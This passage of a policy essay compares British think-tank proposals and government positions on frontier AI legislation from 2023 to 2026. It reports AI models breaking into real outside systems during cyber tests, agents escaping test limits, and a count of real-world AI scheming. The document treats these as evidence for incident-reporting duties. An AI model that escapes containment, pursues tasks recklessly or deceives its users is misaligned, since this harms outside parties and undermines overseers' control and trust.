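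In the paper, TBI and its co-authors warned that a hasty bill would be badly targeted, quickly out of date and harmful to AISI's relations with companies. They nevertheless suggested early 2025, only about five months away, as the ideal time to introduce a bill.

### Access and adoption in 2025 and 2026

The bill did not appear, and TBI turned more of its attention to getting people and governments to use AI. In September 2025 it published a poll with the research company Ipsos, in which 39% of Britons saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as an opportunity. TBI's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025) treated distrust mainly as an obstacle to adoption, and reported that 38% of respondents named a lack of trust in AI's output as their main barrier to using it.

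In January 2026, TBI's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* applied similar priorities to national power. It told governments that full self-sufficiency in AI was too slow and expensive, and for most countries impossible. It advised them to control a few critical systems, steer others through regulation, purchasing and standards, and rely on foreign suppliers for the rest, on terms they had negotiated. The first two of its seven recommendations were to secure access to frontier models and to speed up adoption, and none of the seven was a law on frontier developers. TBI wanted governments to balance innovation with safeguards, but warned that a country whose rules differed sharply from those of the major AI powers might have trouble getting those powers' best models.

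TBI's concern had shifted since June 2023, when it feared that companies would outgrow the state. By January 2026, Blair was warning in his foreword that failing to use the best systems was among the greatest threats to sovereignty. The two fears are compatible, since a government can depend on a company's model and still employ people who know how to test it. But they can lead to different policies, because a minister who worries most about losing access has a reason to avoid any rule that might annoy the supplier.

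*Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (July 2026) is TBI's most explicit statement on regulation. "Techlash" is its name for the growing public hostility to AI. TBI wrote that AI "demands a more capable state, not simply new regulation", and that not every country needed a comprehensive legislative framework. It put more weight on AI assurance, a system of testers, auditors and certification bodies that check whether AI products are trustworthy, with regulatory oversight in support. It opposed "bans and moratoriums", chiefly on new data centres, and compared them to the political reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima, which it blamed for decades of stagnation. The comparison also supports frontier rules, because those accidents turned the public against nuclear power, and preventing an AI disaster is a large part of the case for such rules.

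Blair took the same message to a wider audience that September, warning that slower adoption could leave countries poorer, as Koopman reported in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'* (2026). The recent work listed on the Tony Blair Institute's *Shaping policy & debate* page covers assurance, open-source AI, industrial policy and an "AI-enabled state", but includes nothing specifically on a British frontier AI bill.

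TBI has mostly changed its emphasis rather than its position. In these later papers it did not withdraw its support for a narrow frontier law or a statutory AISI, and the capable state of 2026 closely resembles the strategic state of 2023. Its view of a new regulator had changed earlier. In June 2023 it told ministers to set one up in the medium term, but by September 2024 it thought only that one might eventually be needed. TBI also once suggested helping to coordinate a slowdown in AI, whereas it now worries mainly that governments will hold AI back.

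### Money from technology donors

Critics connect TBI's enthusiasm for AI with its funding. *The AI Revolution Is Not a People's Revolution*, published by Tech Policy Press, says that TBI has received £250 million from Larry Ellison, the founder of the American technology company Oracle, and calls this the largest sum any British think tank has received. The article accuses Blair of promoting "subservience and acquiescence" to the United States and its technology, and of neglecting inequality and the cost of living.

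The second charge is too sweeping for TBI as a whole, since its July 2026 commentary discussed job losses and the concentration of wealth, and asked governments to prepare support for workers. The concern about money is harder to dismiss. Oracle rents out computing power and sells software to governments, so it stands to gain if states adopt AI quickly and rely on foreign suppliers, as TBI recommends. That shows a shared interest, but it doesn't show that Ellison influenced the advice.

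Some of TBI's proposals would have been inconvenient for its donor. The customer checks and reports it wanted from large compute providers in 2023 would have applied to companies like Oracle. But these duties were fairly light, and they have been much less prominent in TBI's work since.

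## The points in dispute and the evidence since 2023

The AI bill that Labour ministers were drafting in 2024 never reached Parliament, and the government did not announce one in the King's Speech of May 2026. Five questions still divide the institutes and ministers, and there is now evidence on each.

### Can existing regulators reach the developers?

Ministers admitted in 2023 that no single regulator was likely to cover large language models directly, so the disagreement is mostly about the remedy. Ministers chose to monitor the problem. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted separate duties on developers, while the Tony Blair Institute's joint 2024 paper prioritised funding and powers for existing regulators. The institute also pointed out in that paper that some fields, such as educational technology, had no regulator.

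Funding is only part of the problem. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that financial regulators were not "doing enough" about AI and were exposing the public and the financial system to harm, according to *AI in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm HFW. Those regulators already have wide powers over banks and insurers, so this problem differs from the one Michael Birtwistle raised in 2023, that few regulators have power over the developers of AI models.

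In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, described uncertain legal liability and a fragmented set of regulators. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wanted a new oversight body with authority over the whole AI supply chain.

The government has since tried to regulate developers through their customers, with its amendment of 19 October 2026 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services. Smith reads the clause to mean that a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its model. The clause's inspection and testing powers would then apply to the developer, with sanctions if it refused. Ministers plan to add the detail through secondary legislation after consulting industry, according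 to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

This extends the sector-led approach quite far up the supply chain. But the power depends on who uses the model, so a dangerous model that no essential service relied on would probably fall outside it. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the bill was still going through Parliament four days later.

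### Do voluntary commitments hold?

By 2024 no party to the dispute wanted to rely on voluntary measures indefinitely. In February that year, the Conservative government wrote that such measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems, as Computer Weekly reported. CLTR supported some binding duties. TBI and its co-authors did too in their joint paper, but they wanted to keep AISI out of enforcement.

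AISI's access to models has been uneven. In May 2024 MPs raised concerns about suggestions that some developers had not let it test their models before release, according to Wired-Gov. The AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that by October 2026 AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" (Narayan 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). So the voluntary system was working, but ministers evidently did not take it for granted.

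Officials also need more than access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, or that it will act when AISI judges a model more dangerous than the company does.

### The 2026 test incidents under each scheme

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

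OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when several of its agents escaped the limits of a test. In response, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting rules existed and whether voluntary commitments were enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

If one of the systems had belonged to a British developer, the developer would have had no AI-specific duty under the white paper to tell anyone about the incident. Older law might have required it to report a loss of personal data to the data protection regulator. The government's central risk team could have recorded the incident if it had heard about it, but could not have ordered the developer to stop.

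TBI's 2023 plan would have helped more before the test than after it. Sentinel was supposed to study how to contain advanced AI and might have found the weakness in the set-up. Developers would have reported large training runs, but TBI proposed no general duty to report accidents during testing. Sentinel could not have ordered a stop on its own authority, because even on TBI's timetable it might not have become an international regulator until 2028.

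The 2024 joint paper came closer, because the Tony Blair Institute and its co-authors wanted a frontier bill to cover incident reporting, mainly to find risks that appear after a model's release. A test that accidentally reaches a real company falls somewhere between testing and release, so whether the developer had to report it would have depended on the bill's wording. The paper also left open which body would receive the report. Ministers might have had temporary powers to penalise the developer, perhaps by delaying a release, but a penalty after the event would not have stopped the test.

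CLTR's 2025 proposals give the clearest answer. They would have required the developer to report a serious incident to the government and allowed ministers to direct the developer's actions in an emergency. But a break-in at one firm would probably not have been serious enough to count as an emergency. Ministers would also have had to learn about the test while it was running. If it was taking place in America, their main leverage would have been the developer's business in Britain.

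In this case the duty to report would therefore have mattered more than the power to stop. Anthropic published its incidents although no British law required it to, and a duty to report is most useful when a company would prefer not to disclose them. The government has moved some way towards this view. In October Narayan said officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and were considering how organisations could identify and report near misses.

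### Can Britain act alone?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British law on frontier AI on 6 December 2026. He told the BBC that it could leave the country without access to the newest models, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, also reported that Reynolds thought a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive. Officials feared that even creating a new regulator might end AISI's early access to American systems.

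This is close to what TBI had been arguing since January, when it told governments to prioritise access to frontier models. Losing that access would be serious. According to Narayan, officials in two government pilots used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. Smith notes that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own to fall back on.

The best available figures on how likely a country is to lose access to new AI models come from GovAI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith cites these figures as a warning against regulation. But the gap between the EU, which has binding rules for frontier developers, and Britain, which has none, is four percentage points, and some of it may have nothing to do with AI law. The figures also count short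 delays the same as outright refusals, and minor releases the same as important ones. They are better evidence that a country may have some difficulty getting new models than that it would lose access to them.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. CLTR's proposals mostly rest on the same idea, since a foreign company that wants to keep its British customers has a reason to comply. A duty to report serious incidents is unlikely to make a company leave a large market, but it might well skip or postpone a British release if it needed approval first. Reynolds's argument is therefore much stronger against an approval requirement than against a duty to report.

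AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, so ministers avoid a law that might offend them, which keeps AISI dependent. CLTR warned in 2024 that voluntary access would make the government too deferential. One way out of this cycle is to rely less on foreign suppliers. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reported this view as a response to peers who wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

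Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case for both sides. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed, Chinese developers are releasing more of these models, which are difficult to control once released. Parliament could regulate British firms that use such a model, but it has little power over a developer in China that sells nothing in Britain. Reynolds is right that countries need to act together on this. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a global code.

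### Is it worse to legislate too early or too late?

Ministers warned against legislating too early, as did TBI's joint paper, while CLTR warned against starting too late. The joint paper contains good evidence for waiting. The Tony Blair Institute and its co-authors judged that frontier systems posed only limited cyber, biological and national security risks, which did not yet justify restrictive rules. Two years later, two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours, Constantin reported. A law built around the risks of 2024 could have looked dated very quickly. But TBI and its co-authors wanted the first bill to improve the government's knowledge and leave technical details to officials, and such a law would have been useful when the test incidents came to light.

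In May 2024 MPs on the science committee pressed ministers on when they would legislate, asking which criteria would trigger a law, such as a model's performance or the compute used to train it, according to Computer Weekly. CLTR had made much the same complaint that February. Peers were still debating the case for a cross-sector AI bill in June 2026, at the request of the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

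That autumn Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese, he reasoned that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks being sued. Neither of Narayan's reasons applies to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, which are the ones AISI is testing.

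Waiting has not prevented hurried legislation in Britain either. Smith complained that the government introduced its AI clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament probably one day to examine it properly. In 2023 ministers quoted a warning about rushed rules from Sir Patrick Vallance. He is now Lord Vallance and chairs the prime minister's AI Taskforce.

Parliament can amend a clumsy reporting duty within a year or two, but the release of a dangerous open-weight model can't be undone. A strict licensing system could also do lasting damage if it drove companies away for good. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for the lighter measures, most of which both institutes asked for first.

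### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Some respondents to the 2023 consultation thought that focusing on extreme risks would draw attention away from harms people were already suffering. According to SCL, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found in February 2024 that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more about near-term security and societal risks, as well as opportunities.

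AISI's far larger budget gives this some support, but it doesn't show that existing regulators would have received the difference if AISI had never existed. Narayan's October statement is stronger evidence. He began with deepfake fraud and "nudification" tools, which people use to humiliate and blackmail others. The measures he then announced concerned frontier testing, cyber defence, AI agents and checks on developers' claims. None was aimed at either abuse, although ministers may be dealing with them elsewhere.

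Neither institute argued for neglecting present harms. TBI and its co-authors thought a frontier bill was justified only if it came with more money for existing regulators and a timetable for closing other gaps. They objected to calling it "the AI bill" because the name would suggest that ministers had dealt with everything. CLTR designed its incident reporting to pick up faulty benefits decisions as well as rogue agents. In 2026, Parliament investigated frontier safety as well as financial regulation and human rights.

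The dispute has also changed. In 2023, AI systems acting against their users' wishes were mostly a prediction. In 2026, CLTR published a count of real-world "scheming", cases in which an AI system appears to pursue an unintended goal by covert or deceptive means. It searched for exchanges that users had posted publicly and found that monthly incidents rose about fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026.

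The count is useful because the cases come from ordinary use rather than from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. It cannot show that models became five times more likely to scheme. If people used AI agents three times as much by the end of the period, the rate per use would have risen by only about two-thirds. News coverage may also have made users more likely to notice odd behaviour and post about it. Successful deception, on the other hand, would often go unrecorded. It is also rarely possible to tell from a screenshot whether a model was deceiving its user or had made a mistake. Companies hold logs that could answer some of these questions, which is a fair argument for CLTR's reporting duty.

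### The MPs' ten gaps

In *Guardrails for growth*, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee brought together many of these arguments and also called for a regulator separate from AISI. The table compares eight of the ten gaps they identified with what the two institutes had asked for.

| Gap identified by MPs | CLTR | TBI |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Partial: asked ministers to set out the scope of frontier rules | Partial: praised companies' pledge to define intolerable risks, but left open whether to make it law |
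| Legal powers of access to models | Close match, from 2024 | Partial: voluntary at first in 2023; left for later decision in 2024 |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Partial: wanted outside researchers to scrutinise models | Close match: third-party assessment in 2024, assurance in 2026 |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Partial: reports of large training runs | Partial: reports of large runs, and research on containment |
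| Safety evidence before release | Partial: regular updates on how companies assess risk | Partial: duties to manage and report risks |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Close match, from 2025 | Close match, from 2024 |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | Close match for emergencies, from 2025 | Partial: delayed release as a possible penalty |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | No close match: worried that release rules could harm competition | Largely opposed in 2024: wanted strong evidence before any limits on open models |

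Neither institute's main demands covered the other two gaps, legal liability and whistleblower protection. CLTR is closer than TBI to the MPs' position on hard powers, while TBI is closer on independent checking. The MPs also want a separate frontier regulator now, which TBI and its co-authors had thought might eventually be needed.

None of this shows that the institutes persuaded the committee. Its first session, on 13 October, featured former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally AISI and government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Neither institute was on the panels. The MPs had many other reasons to reach similar conclusions, including incidents over the summer in which AI agents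 broke out of tests.

They also went further than either institute by suggesting that developers might need a general statutory duty to prevent harm. TBI and CLTR had mostly asked for specific duties, such as reporting an incident or giving AISI access to a model. A general duty could cover dangers nobody had listed in advance, but developers would find it harder to know whether they had done enough.
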